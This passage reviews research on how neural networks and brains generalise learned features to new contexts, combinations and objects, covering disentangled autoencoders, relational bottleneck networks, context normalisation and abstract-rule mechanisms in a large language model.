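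The researchers tested the weakening effect in two large models by replacing the non-linear function in one block with the identity function and measuring the representation just after that block. In DINOv3, an image encoder, $\alpha$ for shape rose or stayed the same in every layer. In Gemma 4, a language model, they tested 18 bilingual concepts, such as the step from an English word to its Spanish translation, with 80 word pairs for each. The score rose for all 18, and readouts transferred at least as well as before for 17 of them. But accuracy rose by only about one percentage point on average, so the non-linear function in a single block seems to explain little of the readouts' remaining error.

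### A reversed axis in the human hippocampus

A negative $\alpha$ can also occur in the brain. Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position and gaze*, recorded 726 neurons in 21 people being monitored for epilepsy. The participants used a joystick to chase coloured squares (the prey) across a screen. When there were two prey, they could choose which to pursue.

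The researchers fitted a readout to tell from neural activity whether the participant's own marker was on the left or the right of the screen. Position is the intended feature, and the context is whose position it is. The same readout was right 73 per cent of the time when applied to activity related to the chosen prey, but only 32 per cent of the time for the prey that the participant did not pursue, where guessing would give 50 per cent. A readout fitted to the chosen prey was right 26 per cent of the time for the prey not pursued.

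Chericoni and colleagues explain that the axis was reversed. The activity still contained the position of the unchosen prey, since swapping the two answers would have raised the accuracies to 68 and 74 per cent. They therefore count this as a form of generalisation. But someone has to know when to swap the answers, and without the swap the readout does worse than guessing. In the terms of the opening section, the encoding condition fails, because the value that meant "left" in the training context now occurs when the prey is on the right.

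The same experiment also showed that a readout can transfer poorly between two closely related codes. The researchers fitted a linear transformation that predicted the neural map of the unchosen prey from that of the chosen prey. It explained 85 per cent of the variation in cases left out of the fit, far more than for any other pair of maps, yet this pair had the worst transfer. This is possible because a linear transformation can include a reversal, which a fixed readout cannot correct for.

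Part of the reversal might come from the game, because a player who chases one prey to the left may leave the other on the right. The researchers used a model of each neuron's firing that can separate correlated positions. This reduces the concern but may not remove it.

### Alignment that grows with learning

Directions that are not parallel at first can become parallel. Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, recorded neural activity in two monkeys, starting with their first session on a new task. The monkeys saw a colour and then a shape, and the XOR of the two determined whether they got a reward. For example, blue followed by a square and green followed by a diamond led to a reward, but the other two pairs did not.

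Early in training, readouts could recover colour, shape and the XOR from activity in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex. Later the colour and shape signals weakened, while the XOR remained as easy to read. The neurons had moved towards a code that represents little besides the XOR. Simulated networks that learned the task while keeping their activity low developed the same kind of code. In this code the XOR is an abstract variable, so a readout for it transfers between colours, but the shape axis reverses from one colour to the other. Which variables generalise therefore depends on the task the learner had to solve.

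The researchers then added a second pair of colours, pink and khaki, which signalled the same two rules as blue and green. The colour pair is context here, and the rule is the intended feature. For each neuron, they measured how strongly its activity distinguished the two rules with the old colours and with the new ones. Across neurons, the correlation between the two measurements was −0.15 at first, which did not differ significantly from zero, and 0.37 by the end of training. For shape, the corresponding correlation rose from 0.15 to 0.48.

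Readouts fitted with one pair of colours also transferred better to the other pair as training went on, although a readout fitted and tested on the same pair recovered the rule equally well at the start and at the end. The neurons already carried the information about the new colours, and learning made the way they encoded it more similar to the code for the old colours. Reward expectation cannot explain this result for the rule, because the measurements were taken before the shape appeared. It could explain why readouts for the XOR transferred to the new colours almost immediately, since the XOR determines whether a reward will follow.

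### Does the geometry change behaviour?

Researchers fit the readouts to these recordings, so a brain might have a geometry that lets a readout generalise across contexts without using it. *Data Distributional Properties As Inductive Bias for Systematic Generalization* (2025) finds that trained networks with more parallel directions for shape tended to be more accurate on unseen combinations. Some other difference between the networks could have caused both the parallel directions and the accuracy.

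Zeng and Wang tested language models on the reversal task with nonsense words. They counted a session as showing inference if the model answered above chance on the first trial after the error that revealed a switch. Larger models passed this test more often than smaller ones, but less often than people. In the sessions that passed, the models' higher layers represented the hidden rule in a more abstract format.

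Further training on sequences from the task increased the parallelism score by about 33 per cent and cross-condition generalisation by about 13 per cent. Zeng and Wang also trained the higher layers towards an abstract geometry, which made sessions with inference 2.7 times as common. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but training that arranges a model's activity by the hidden rule may also teach it to recognise the rule, so parallel directions may not explain all of the improvement.

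## Held-out combinations of shape, size and position

Studies of disentangled representations leave some combinations of features out of the encoder's training data, so they test the encoder as well as the readout. The readout tests on monkeys did not test the encoder in this way. In a disentangled representation, each factor that varies in the data has its own coordinate, which no other factor affects. In the pair (1, −1) for a blue square, for example, one number depends only on shape and the other only on colour. Parallel directions are a weaker requirement, since they can run diagonally across several coordinates.

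Researchers hope that a network which has separated shape from position can handle a square on the right of a picture, even if it has seen squares only on the left and other shapes on the right. The shape and the position are both familiar, and only their combination is new. Retention and stability hold in these tests, but encoding and coverage are in doubt. The encoder may not give the unfamiliar picture the right coordinates, and whatever comes after the encoder may not be able to handle two coordinates that it has never received together.

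### Squares that never appear on the right

Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, tested this with variational autoencoders. The encoder of such a network turns a picture $x$ into a few numbers $z$, and a decoder redraws the picture from them. A common version, the β-VAE, minimises

$$\text{reconstruction error} + \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z \mid x) \,\|\, \mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)$$

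The second term measures how far the encoder's output distribution is from independent standard normal distributions. A larger $\beta$ tends to give more disentangled coordinates but less accurate reconstructed images.

One of the two datasets, dSprites, contains white squares, ellipses and hearts on a black background, which vary in shape, size, rotation, horizontal position and vertical position. The other, 3D Shapes, shows a coloured object in a room with a coloured floor and walls. The researchers removed three different portions of dSprites:

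- A single cell. They divided each of the five factors into three bins, which gives 243 combinations, and removed one of them: ellipses in the bottom-right corner within a certain range of sizes and rotations.
- A whole range. They removed all squares on the right half of the picture, whatever their size, rotation or height. This is about a sixth of the data.
- All shapes on the right half, which makes the test one of extrapolation.

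To score disentanglement, they used a method by Eastwood and Williams that predicts the true factors from the coordinates. Let $p_{ij}$ be the share of coordinate $i$'s weight that goes into predicting factor $j$, and $K$ the number of factors. The usual score for a coordinate is

$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{K} p_{ij} \log_K p_{ij}$$

With two factors, shape and position, a coordinate scores 1 if it is used only for shape, 0 if it is used equally for both, and 0.53 if the split is 90:10.

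All the networks could redraw the ellipses from the missing cell, and all failed on the squares and on extrapolation, whatever their disentanglement score. When they failed, networks with entangled coordinates tended to draw a blob in the right place, while those with disentangled coordinates drew the most similar shape they had seen there. Montero and colleagues conclude that the networks succeed on the missing cell because it closely resembles the training pictures around it, not because they recombine factors.

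Perhaps redrawing a picture gives a network too little reason to combine factors. The researchers therefore also trained networks to take one picture and change a single property, such as its shape, to match another picture. These are the errors on dSprites, where lower is better:

| Removed from training | Disentanglement score | Error on training pictures | Error on removed combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
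| Single cell | 0.96 | 36.6 | 13.7 |
| Whole range | 0.71 | 50.1 | 346.1 |
| Extrapolation | 0.82 | 31.7 | 19,138.8 |

The task produced high disentanglement scores without any extra pressure from $\beta$, but the pattern of success and failure stayed the same.

### Whether the encoder or the decoder fails

A picture can be wrong either because the encoder gives the square on the right the coordinates of an ellipse or because the decoder draws the wrong shape from correct coordinates.

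In the 2021 experiments, the researchers also tested the decoder alone by removing the encoder and giving the decoder the true values of the factors, which are perfectly disentangled. The decoder's overall error was lower, but it still could not draw the missing combinations.

Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Lost in Latent Space*, examined the encoder. They again used the task of changing one property, and combined the coordinates of the two pictures as

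$$z_{\text{out}} = (1 - c) \odot z_{\text{original}} + c \odot z_{\text{other}}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the vectors coordinate by coordinate. In one version, $c$ is 1 for the property to be changed and 0 for the others. If an ellipse on the right is (−1, 1) and a square on the left is (1, −1), taking the shape from the square gives (1, 1), a square on the right. The networks they present typically had disentanglement scores above 0.95 on a scale that ends at 1.

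These networks still failed when they had to encode an unseen combination. On dSprites and 3D Shapes, the encoder shifted the coordinates of such pictures towards those of combinations it was trained on. The redrawn pictures usually had the right position or colour but the wrong shape, such as an ellipse instead of a square or a sphere instead of a pill. On MPI3D, which contains pictures of objects on a robot arm, the shift was smaller but the coordinates became more variable.

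Two further tests rule out the decoder as the only cause. Encoders made the same kind of error when trained directly to predict the true factors and when trained to work with a frozen decoder that had learned from the complete data. Encoding and coverage therefore both fail, and repairing only one would not be enough. The encoder's errors also limit what a network can gain by ignoring position. If the encoder represents a square on the right as an ellipse, a readout that uses only the shape coordinate will still output "ellipse".

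### Factors that share the same pixels

The same networks succeeded with other combinations. When Montero and colleagues removed rooms with a warm floor colour and a cold wall colour from the training data, the encoder gave the missing rooms the right coordinates and the decoder drew them correctly. The network can learn floor and wall colour separately because they affect different pixels, whereas shape and position affect the same ones. A pixel on the right may be white for a square and black for a heart, and moving either shape slightly can change the pixel's colour.

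A network designed to learn both discrete and continuous coordinates also failed on dSprites, which suggests that the failures don't occur just because shape, unlike position, has only a few separate values. Another network, designed to capture more complex relations between factors, succeeded with floor and wall colours but failed with shape.

Montero and colleagues conclude that the networks learn to associate pictures with factors without learning how the factors combine to produce a picture. *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation*, by Montero, Bowers and Malhotra (2024), repeats the negative conclusion about disentangled models, then examines models that represent each object in a scene separately.

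### Nine combinations out of twenty-five

A counting example shows why interactions matter so much. Suppose an answer depends on two factors with five values each, such as size and position, which gives 25 combinations. If each factor makes its own contribution and the two simply add up, the answer is

$$y_{ij} = a_i + b_j$$

There are ten contributions, but only nine of them are free, because adding 1 to every $a_i$ and subtracting 1 from every $b_j$ changes nothing. Nine well-chosen combinations therefore determine all 25. One choice is the first row and the first column of the table, which form an L. Every other answer then follows from three known ones:

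$$y_{ij} = y_{i1} + y_{1j} - y_{11}$$

If the first size in the first position gives 3, the fourth size in the first position gives 8, and the first size in the fifth position gives 7, then the fourth size in the fifth position must give 12.

Which combinations are chosen matters as much as how many. Nine combinations that form a three-by-three block leave out two sizes and two positions. With a good choice, the share of combinations needed falls quickly as factors are added. Five additive factors with five values each need 21 combinations out of 3,125.

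An interaction between the factors removes the guarantee. If the answer is $a_i + b_j + c_{ij}$, then $c_{ij}$ can be zero in the nine known cells and take any value in the other 16 without changing the training data. The smallest example is exclusive-or. With two shapes and two colours, three cells would determine the fourth if the contributions were additive, but for exclusive-or this calculation gives the wrong answer.

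### Predicting the factors from a picture

*Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* tested 17 approaches, with more than 2,000 trained networks, on a design much like the L. Each network had to predict the factors from a picture. On MPI3D, the test of new combinations varied the two axes of the robot arm, which have 40 settings each. The training pictures had at least one axis in one of its first six settings, which covers about 28 per cent of the combinations, and the test used the rest.

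The table shows $R^2$ in per cent for an ordinary convolutional network and for one that also receives the coordinates of each pixel. A score of 100 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. The dSprites figures come from a version with limited rotation, because a square looks the same after a quarter turn.

| Dataset and network | Random split | New combinations | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
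|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D Shapes, ordinary | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.3 | 48.9 |
| dSprites, ordinary | 100.0 | 53.3 | 99.7 | 78.4 |
| dSprites, with pixel coordinates | 100.0 | 99.1 | 99.0 | 77.2 |
| MPI3D, ordinary | 99.8 | 34.7 | 26.3 | 18.3 |
| MPI3D, with pixel coordinates | 98.6 | 27.7 | 18.5 | 15.3 |

In 3D Shapes, the floor, walls and object are always in about the same places, so the network can get each colour from about the same pixels in every image. The new combinations in dSprites involved only rotation and position, so the difficulty is not limited to shape. Giving the network pixel coordinates almost removed the difficulty on dSprites but did not help on MPI3D, where the network first has to find the robot arm. Photographs were not harder than computer-generated pictures of the same arm.

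Pretraining did not solve the problem either. On the new combinations in MPI3D, pretraining on a large version of ImageNet raised one network's score from 26.1 to 37.0 and lowered another's from 26.3 to 23.8.

When a single factor took a value outside the trained range, the networks still predicted the other factors well. Their estimates of the unfamiliar factor shifted towards its training average, much as the networks of Kang and colleagues defaulted to a constant. A network can therefore get a new size wrong and still predict colour well.

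The researchers blame the encoder because a readout given the true factors instead of an encoder's output scored at least 99 per cent on every split. This is consistent with the failure of Montero's decoder on perfect inputs, since the decoder had to generate an image from them, while the readout only had to copy its inputs or, at most, reverse their sign.

The study also found a correlation of 0.63 between disentanglement and performance, which seems to conflict with Montero and colleagues' results. But the researchers measured disentanglement on training and test pictures together. An encoder that handles new combinations well will score higher on disentanglement for that reason alone, so the correlation does not show that disentanglement causes better performance. The disentangled networks also did worse overall than networks trained directly to predict the factors.

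### A guarantee for products

Some interactions still allow a guarantee. Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Extrapolate*, assume that the answer is a sum of a few products:

$$h(a, b) = \sum_{k=1}^{p} f_k(a)\, g_k(b)$$

The additive case fits this form with two products, $a \times 1$ and $1 \times b$. A five-by-five table built from $p$ products has $p(10 - p)$ free numbers, which is 9 for one product, 16 for two and all 25 for five. A learner can therefore leave out more combinations when the interaction needs fewer products.

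Their theorem divides the values of each factor into two groups, which splits the table into four blocks. Training must cover three of the blocks, and the block where both factors are in their first group must vary enough to reveal all $p$ products. If the training error $R_{\text{train}}$ is small enough, then

$$R_{\text{test}} \le R_{\text{train}} \cdot \kappa^2\left(1 + 64\,\frac{M^4}{\sigma^4}\right)$$

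even when the test includes the fourth block. Here $\kappa$ measures how thinly training covers the required blocks, $M$ is the largest possible answer, and $\sigma$ is small when the products are hard to tell apart. Since one training distribution has to cover three blocks, $\kappa$ is at least 3, and the bound is always more than nine times the training error. It is useful only for networks that fit their training data very closely.

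Netanyahu and colleagues use this result to turn extrapolation into a problem of new combinations. Their network describes a new input by a training input, the anchor, and the difference between the two. In the bar-length task, training covered lengths from 30 to 70. A bar of 90 is an anchor of 60 plus a difference of 30. Both occur in training, but never together, because a difference of 30 takes the network from 30 to 60 or from 40 to 70. With anchor $x'$ and difference $\Delta$, the parabola becomes

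$$210 - \frac{(x' + \Delta - 50)^2}{12} = \Big[210 - \frac{(x' - 50)^2}{12}\Big] - \frac{(x' - 50)\,\Delta}{6} - \frac{\Delta^2}{12}$$

This is a sum of three products, so a network that is restricted to three products and fits the training data exactly would also give the right answer at 90, which is about 77. Extending the slope gives 110.

The guarantee depends on the same formula holding beyond the trained range. If the true curve turned sharply at 75, the training data would not show it, and the network would keep following the old parabola. The method also requires inputs that can be meaningfully subtracted from each other. This is easy for lengths but not for raw photographs, because pixel differences are a poor measure of a change in shape or viewpoint.

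### Why a disentangled input may not be enough

An ordinary network may fail on held-out combinations even when the data has a product structure and the input is perfectly disentangled. Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, trained networks to draw a blurred spot at position $(x, y)$, using separate input units for $x$ and $y$. The training set left out all spots in a central square, but every value of $x$ and every value of $y$ appeared in spots outside it.

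When given coordinates in the missing area, the networks drew several spots at once. Their output was close to a mixture of training pictures with the same $x$ and training pictures with the same $y$. The networks thus used the two coordinates separately, but they added up stored pictures instead of drawing a spot where the coordinates meet.

To see where the separation is lost, Liang and colleagues measured how the activity $r$ of each layer changes with a small step in $x$ or in $y$:

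$$F = 1 - \frac{|r_x \cdot r_y|}{\lVert r_x \rVert^2 + \lVert r_y \rVert^2}$$

where $r_x$ and $r_y$ are the two changes. The score is 1 if they are at right angles and falls to 0.5 if they are identical. It declined gradually from layer to layer, and the representation became especially distorted in the missing area. Disentangled coordinates in one layer therefore do not ensure that later layers keep the factors apart.

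The geometry of the spot explains why adding is the wrong operation. At a pixel $(u, v)$, a spot of width $s$ has the brightness

$$e^{-[(u-x)^2 + (v-y)^2]/2s^2} = e^{-(u-x)^2/2s^2} \times e^{-(v-y)^2/2s^2}$$

which is a vertical stripe at $x$ multiplied by a horizontal stripe at $y$. For each pixel, this is a table with a single product, the easiest case for Netanyahu and colleagues' theorem. But a pixel in the middle of the missing area is almost black in every training picture. The known cells of its table are all close to zero, which leaves little from which to calculate the others.

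Liang and colleagues found two remedies, both of which make the network represent each coordinate as a stripe across the picture. One gives every value of $x$ and every value of $y$ its own map of the picture and penalises complicated maps. Without the penalties, networks with this architecture had the lowest error on familiar positions and the highest on missing ones.

The other remedy adds pictures of single stripes to the training data. Networks trained on stripes alone drew the sum of the two stripes, a plus sign, at new positions. They then learned to keep only the intersection from a few spots, all outside the missing area. Adding stripes also reduced the number of training pictures needed for 90 per cent accuracy, which grew in proportion to the picture's width rather than with its cube, as it did with spots alone.

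These results may also explain an exception in the 2022 experiments of Montero and colleagues. They used a decoder that receives the coordinates of every pixel, and trained it on circles that never appeared in the middle of the picture. The network gave the circles left out of training the right coordinates. Pixel coordinates put position in the same space as the output, much as the stripes do. When the researchers added a second shape and kept only one of the two shapes out of the middle during training, the network failed again, so the help with position did not extend to shape.

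### Showing more combinations

Researchers can train a network on more combinations instead of changing the network itself. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Biological and Artificial Intelligence*, Madan (2024) argues that generalisation depends heavily on the diversity of the training data, as well as on its quantity and the network's architecture. The thesis includes experiments on recognising an object's category and viewpoint together, and argues that diverse data leads networks to form invariant representations, which help them handle unfamiliar data.

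The counting example suggests that more combinations help because each one fixes another value that an interaction could otherwise take freely. A network trained on images of a chair from many angles has fewer ways to treat "chair from the left" as a special case. Montero and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since every network handled one missing cell in 243 but none handled a missing sixth of the data. However, these results do not separate the benefits of diversity from those of similarity, because a network trained on more combinations has also been trained on closer neighbours of the missing one.

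The ambiguity in CLIP's results on sketches also makes it hard to interpret the success of large vision models with unusual combinations. Results from diffusion models, which turn noise into an image step by step, are another reason for caution. In earlier work that Liang and colleagues describe, one such model also drew several familiar spots when asked for one in a new position. Another study found that diffusion models assemble new images from local patches of their training images. Liang and colleagues consider it an open question whether the architecture of large vision and language models helps them combine factors in ways that the small networks in their own study could not.

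## Rules applied to unseen objects: keeping only relations

Held-out combinations still consist of shapes, sizes and positions that appeared separately in the network's training data. People can also apply a rule to entirely new objects. Webb, Sinha and Cohen (2020) recount in *Emergent Symbols through Binding in External Memory* that seven-month-old infants who have heard sequences such as "ga ni ga" and "li na li" recognise the same pattern in new syllables. In this pattern, called ABA, the first and third items match.

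Suppose a network receives pictures of a cat, a dog and the same cat, and compares every picture with every other. If a match counts as 1 and a mismatch as 0, the result is this table:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Third | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The sequence cup, shoe, cup gives the same table. A readout that receives only the table must give the same output for both sequences, even if it has been trained only on animals. In an ABB sequence, such as cat, dog, dog, the second and third items match instead. The pattern of matches is the intended feature, and the identity of the objects is context.

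### The relational bottleneck

Webb, Frankland and colleagues (2023), in *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction*, use the term "relational bottleneck" for any mechanism that restricts or biases a network's representation towards relations between objects, separate from the features of each object. For objects $x_1, \dots, x_N$, a purely relational representation has the form

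$$R = \{r(x_i, x_j)\}_{i \neq j}$$

where $r$ takes two objects and returns a relation between them. A task is relational if some $R$ of this kind contains everything the input $X$ reveals about the answer $Y$, or $I(R; Y) = I(X; Y)$. Because $R$ is computed from $X$, this is the retention condition from the opening section, with $R$ as the intended feature.

If $r$ could be any function of two objects, it could return both objects unchanged, and the bottleneck would discard nothing. Networks with a relational bottleneck therefore often restrict $r$ to an inner product, $r(x_i, x_j) = \phi(x_i) \cdot \phi(x_j)$, where $\phi$ is the encoder. This reduces each pair to one number that measures their similarity. An earlier design, the Relation Net, instead passes each pair through a general-purpose network, so it can still learn details of the particular objects in its training data.

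### A memory that separates names from pictures

The Emergent Symbol Binding Network (ESBN) of Webb, Sinha and Cohen has an encoder, a recurrent network called the controller, and a memory. The controller produces the answer but never receives the encoder's vectors. Each row of the memory holds the vector of one image and a key, which is a vector that the controller writes and can use as a name for the image, such as "first item". The network processes each image in four steps:

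1. The encoder turns the image into a vector $z$, and the controller produces a new key from what it retrieved at the previous step.
2. The network compares $z$ with each image vector $z_i$ already in memory by taking the inner product $z_i \cdot z$.
3. It retrieves an average of the stored keys $k_i$, weighted by these similarities, along with a confidence value that measures how good the match is.
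4. It stores $z$ and the new key in a new row.

The controller's next input is

$$k_r = g \sum_i w_i\,(k_i, c_i), \qquad w = \text{softmax}(z_i \cdot z), \qquad c_i = \sigma(\gamma\, z_i \cdot z + \beta)$$

The softmax function produces weights that sum to 1, and $\sigma$ produces a confidence between 0 and 1. The parameters $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned during training, while the controller sets the gate $g$, which can reduce the whole input.

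Suppose the inner product is 4 for identical pictures and 0 for different ones, with $\gamma = 2$, $\beta = -4$ and $g = 1$. When the first cat arrives, the memory is empty, so the controller retrieves nothing. When the dog arrives, the controller retrieves the cat's key, the only one in memory, with a confidence of only 0.02. When the second cat arrives, it again retrieves almost exactly the first key, but with a confidence of 0.96. In an ABB sequence, it would retrieve the second key for the third picture. The controller's inputs are the same for cup, shoe, cup, so it can apply what it learned from the animals. The network needs the confidence value because a single stored item always gets a weight of 1, whether it matches or not. Without confidence values, the ESBN scored 50 per cent, which is chance level, on deciding whether two images were the same.

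Webb and colleagues tested the network on 100 images, each showing one written character. They trained it on problems made from some of the characters and tested it on problems made only from the others. Besides the same/different task, there were three tasks with multiple-choice answers. In match-to-sample, the network sees a pair of characters and chooses which of two other pairs has the same relation. In distribution-of-three, it completes a second row so that it contains the same three characters as the first, in any order. In the identity-rules task, it completes a row according to an ABA, ABB or AAA pattern. These are the percentages correct when training used only two characters for same/different and five for the other tasks:

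| Network | Same/different | Match-to-sample | Distribution-of-three | Identity rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESBN | 100.0 | 95.0 | 99.7 | 99.2 |
| Transformer | 72.3 | 79.8 | 32.1 | 67.1 |
| Neural Turing Machine | 53.3 | 80.1 | 34.0 | 64.9 |
| Metalearned Neural Memory | 52.3 | 50.0 | 32.2 | 61.5 |
| LSTM | 54.8 | 60.7 | 34.8 | 62.5 |
| PrediNet | 61.6 | 68.4 | 27.8 | 59.9 |
| Relation Net | 66.8 | 79.6 | 26.5 | 41.4 |
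| Guessing | 50 | 50 | 25 | 25 |

For the same/different task, the training set had only four problems. The other networks could learn the rules, but they learned them in a way that depended on the characters. When training included all 100 characters, five of the six scored at least 93 per cent on the identity rules.

An external memory is not enough to produce this result. The Neural Turing Machine also has one, but its controller receives the image vectors directly. *A Memory-Augmented Neural Network Model of Abstract Rule Learning* (2020) found that, on a similar task, the Neural Turing Machine did only marginally better than an LSTM, a standard recurrent network without an external memory, while the ESBN generalised perfectly.

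The same design can help with new quantities if the network has names for them. *Modelling the development of counting* (2021) trained a network based on the ESBN to select between 1 and 10 items on request. It could then select 11 to 15 items if its count sequence was at least that long. The procedure of counting until the current number matches the requested one is the same for 12 as for 7.

### Rescaling within one problem

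All the networks in the table also used context normalisation, the technique from *Learning Representations that Support Extrapolation*. For each feature of the representation, it subtracts the average over the items of one problem and divides by their standard deviation:

$$\tilde{z}_j = \frac{z_j - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $z_j$ is the feature's value for item $j$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the feature's mean and standard deviation within that problem. A learned gain and shift, the same for every problem, then adjust the result.

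Suppose one feature is size. Three objects with sizes 1, 2 and 3 have an average of 2 and a standard deviation of about 0.82, so their normalised sizes are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Sizes 101, 102 and 103 have an average of 102 and the same standard deviation, so they normalise to the same values, as do sizes 10, 20 and 30. A readout trained on the small objects therefore receives the same values for the large ones as it received in training, and does not have to extrapolate. ReLU networks can extrapolate reliably only along straight lines.

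To test this, Webb and colleagues built a set of visual analogies from green squares that vary in brightness, size, and horizontal and vertical position. In each problem, the step from A to B equals the step from C to D along one of these dimensions, and the network chooses D from seven options. Each dimension has 42 levels, which the researchers divided into six regions of seven. Training used only region 1, with small, dim squares in the upper left, and each later region lies further from it:

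| Method | Region 1 (training) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context normalisation | 99.1 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 72.5 | 71.7 | 61.6 |
| Normalisation over four images from different problems | 83.4 | 56.1 | 51.7 | 50.5 | 47.0 | 46.3 |
| No normalisation | 94.8 | 23.9 | 23.4 | 19.1 | 17.8 | 16.7 |

Guessing would be correct about 14 per cent of the time. In a second test, the researchers multiplied the training levels by 2 to 6, which also enlarged the differences between the squares. Accuracy with context normalisation fell from 77.8 per cent at twice the original scale to 48.7 per cent at six times. Without normalisation, it fell from 20.9 to 16.7 per cent over the same range.

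The perfect transfer in the numerical example depends on the assumption that the encoder measures size accurately at any distance from the training range. Suppose it outputs 1, 2 and 3 for the small objects but 5.0, 5.2 and 5.3 for the large ones. The normalised values for the large objects are then −1.34, 0.27 and 1.07, which are unevenly spaced even though the sizes are evenly spaced. Normalisation brings the readout's inputs close to the range it was trained on, but it doesn't correct the encoder's errors.

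Normalisation also removes absolute size, so no readout can recover whether the third object is larger than 50, or whether the objects differ by 1 unit or by 10. Webb and colleagues needed absolute size when they trained a network to predict the next image of a moving square that changes size. They therefore saved $\mu$ and $\sigma$, had the network predict the change from normalised values, and then reversed the normalisation before drawing the square. On squares that were on average nearly three times as large as those in training, the error was 0.0056, compared with 0.0675 without normalisation.

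Normalisation also makes the ESBN's results harder to interpret. When a problem contains only two items, normalisation turns any feature on which they differ into −1 for one and 1 for the other, however small the difference, and any feature on which they agree into 0 for both. This makes the same/different task much easier. With five training characters, normalisation raised the transformer's accuracy on this task from 73.7 to 100 per cent. The ESBN failed to learn the task without it, even when training included every character. On the identity rules, however, most of the ESBN's advantage comes from the bottleneck itself. Without normalisation, the ESBN still scored 95.2 per cent after training on five characters, and no other network exceeded 38.6 per cent.

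### The encoder must tell new objects apart

A relational readout depends entirely on the similarities between the encoder's vectors. If the encoder gives a new cup and a new shoe the same vector, the sequence cup, shoe, cup is represented as AAA instead of ABA, and nothing later in the network can correct the mistake.

The written characters could be matched without a trained encoder. When Webb and colleagues replaced the encoder with a single layer of random, untrained weights, the ESBN still scored at least 93.8 per cent on every task in the hardest condition, while the transformer fell to about chance. Random weights roughly preserve which images are alike, which is enough when a repeated character is the same image, pixel for pixel, but would not be enough to match two photographs of one cat from different angles.

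Campbell, Kumar and colleagues (2023) ran a harder test with geometric shapes in *Relational Constraints on Neural Networks Reproduce Human Biases Towards Abstract Geometric Regularity*. They trained two networks to remember a shape and find it among six options after a delay. Both used the same pretrained encoder, but one network's readout received only the similarity between the remembered shape and each option, while the other's received all the vectors. Both learned the training problems almost perfectly. When tested on new shapes, with wrong options chosen to look similar to the right one, the relational network came close to human accuracy and the other did much worse. A longer delay lowered the accuracy of both, so a relational readout does not keep the memory of the shape from degrading.

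Training through a bottleneck can improve the encoder. Campbell and Cohen (2024), in *A Relational Inductive Bias for Dimensional Abstraction in Neural Networks*, trained networks to judge how similar two shapes were in size and brightness. The network that computed its answer from the distance between the shapes' vectors learned to represent size and brightness along perpendicular directions, and generalised sooner to values outside the training range. An ordinary network did not separate the two dimensions this way.

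But the encoder also needs suitable training. In a second experiment, the networks had to find the odd one out among six four-sided figures. People do this better with regular figures, such as squares, than with irregular ones, while baboons show no such difference. The relational network showed the human pattern, but a network whose encoder was trained with SimCLR, a standard method that gives altered copies of an image similar representations, resembled the baboons. Both networks chose the figure furthest from the average of the six, so the difference came from what their encoders had learned to treat as similar. Campbell and colleagues trained the encoder in their version of this experiment on distances between geometric features, and this training may explain much of the network's sensitivity to regularity.

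### Which relations pass, and what they leave out

A single similarity score can also leave out the relation that a task requires. A red square, a blue circle and a red circle form the pattern ABA by colour and ABB by shape. With shape and colour coded as in the opening section, their vectors are (1, 1), (−1, −1) and (−1, 1). The third vector's inner product with each of the other two is 0, so the table cannot distinguish the two patterns. Webb and colleagues note that the ESBN can handle relations along only one feature dimension. A later design, the Abstractor, makes several comparisons in parallel, so it can compare colour and shape separately.

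An ordinary inner product also gives the same result in either order, so it cannot represent "larger than". The Abstractor solves this by encoding the two objects differently. If one encoder turns a size $x$ into $(x, 1)$ and the other turns a size $y$ into $(1, -y)$, their inner product is $x - y$, which is positive when the first object is larger.

The designer therefore has to decide in advance which comparisons a network can make, and between which items. In the analogy experiments, normalising over five images at a time instead of the four that make up a problem lowered accuracy in region 2 from 77.0 to 41.5 per cent. Accuracy was only 55.3 per cent even in the training region. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) warn in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* that wrong or overly strict constraints can make a network worse, and that the benefits of built-in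 structure may depend on whether it is still valid in the new setting.

Some tasks depend on the objects themselves, such as deciding whether the first picture shows an animal. A model that keeps only relations fails at these tasks, whatever its encoder and however much it is trained. Human reasoning also combines relations with knowledge about particular objects, and Webb and colleagues suggest a bottleneck that lets through a limited amount of information about the objects.

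Most of these experiments show one object per image on a plain background. The main exception is an older set of analogies by Felix Hill and colleagues, whose images usually contain several objects and variation irrelevant to the rule. On that set's extrapolation test, Webb and colleagues raised accuracy from 62 to 74.2 per cent by normalising each half of the analogy separately. Normalising over the whole analogy gave only 67.6 per cent, little more than the 66.1 per cent from batch normalisation, a standard technique. The ESBN's designers expect that it will need an additional mechanism to select one object at a time in complex scenes.

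### Similar mechanisms in a language model

Large language models have no built-in relational bottleneck, but they can complete ABA patterns. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) gave Llama3-70B two complete examples of an ABA or ABB pattern made from random English tokens (words or parts of words), followed by the first two tokens of a third. The model completed the third example correctly 95 per cent of the time.

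They looked for an explanation in the model's attention heads. Each head compares the current position in the text with earlier ones and gathers information from those that match best. Yang and colleagues propose that the model solves the task in three stages:

- In early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" detect which tokens within an example match, but pass on the position of the matching token instead of its identity. The last token of "cat dog cat" is thus marked as a repeat of the first, which gives it the role A.
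- In middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" use the roles in the complete examples to predict the role of the missing token.
- In late layers, "retrieval heads" find the token that has this role in the unfinished example, and the model outputs it.

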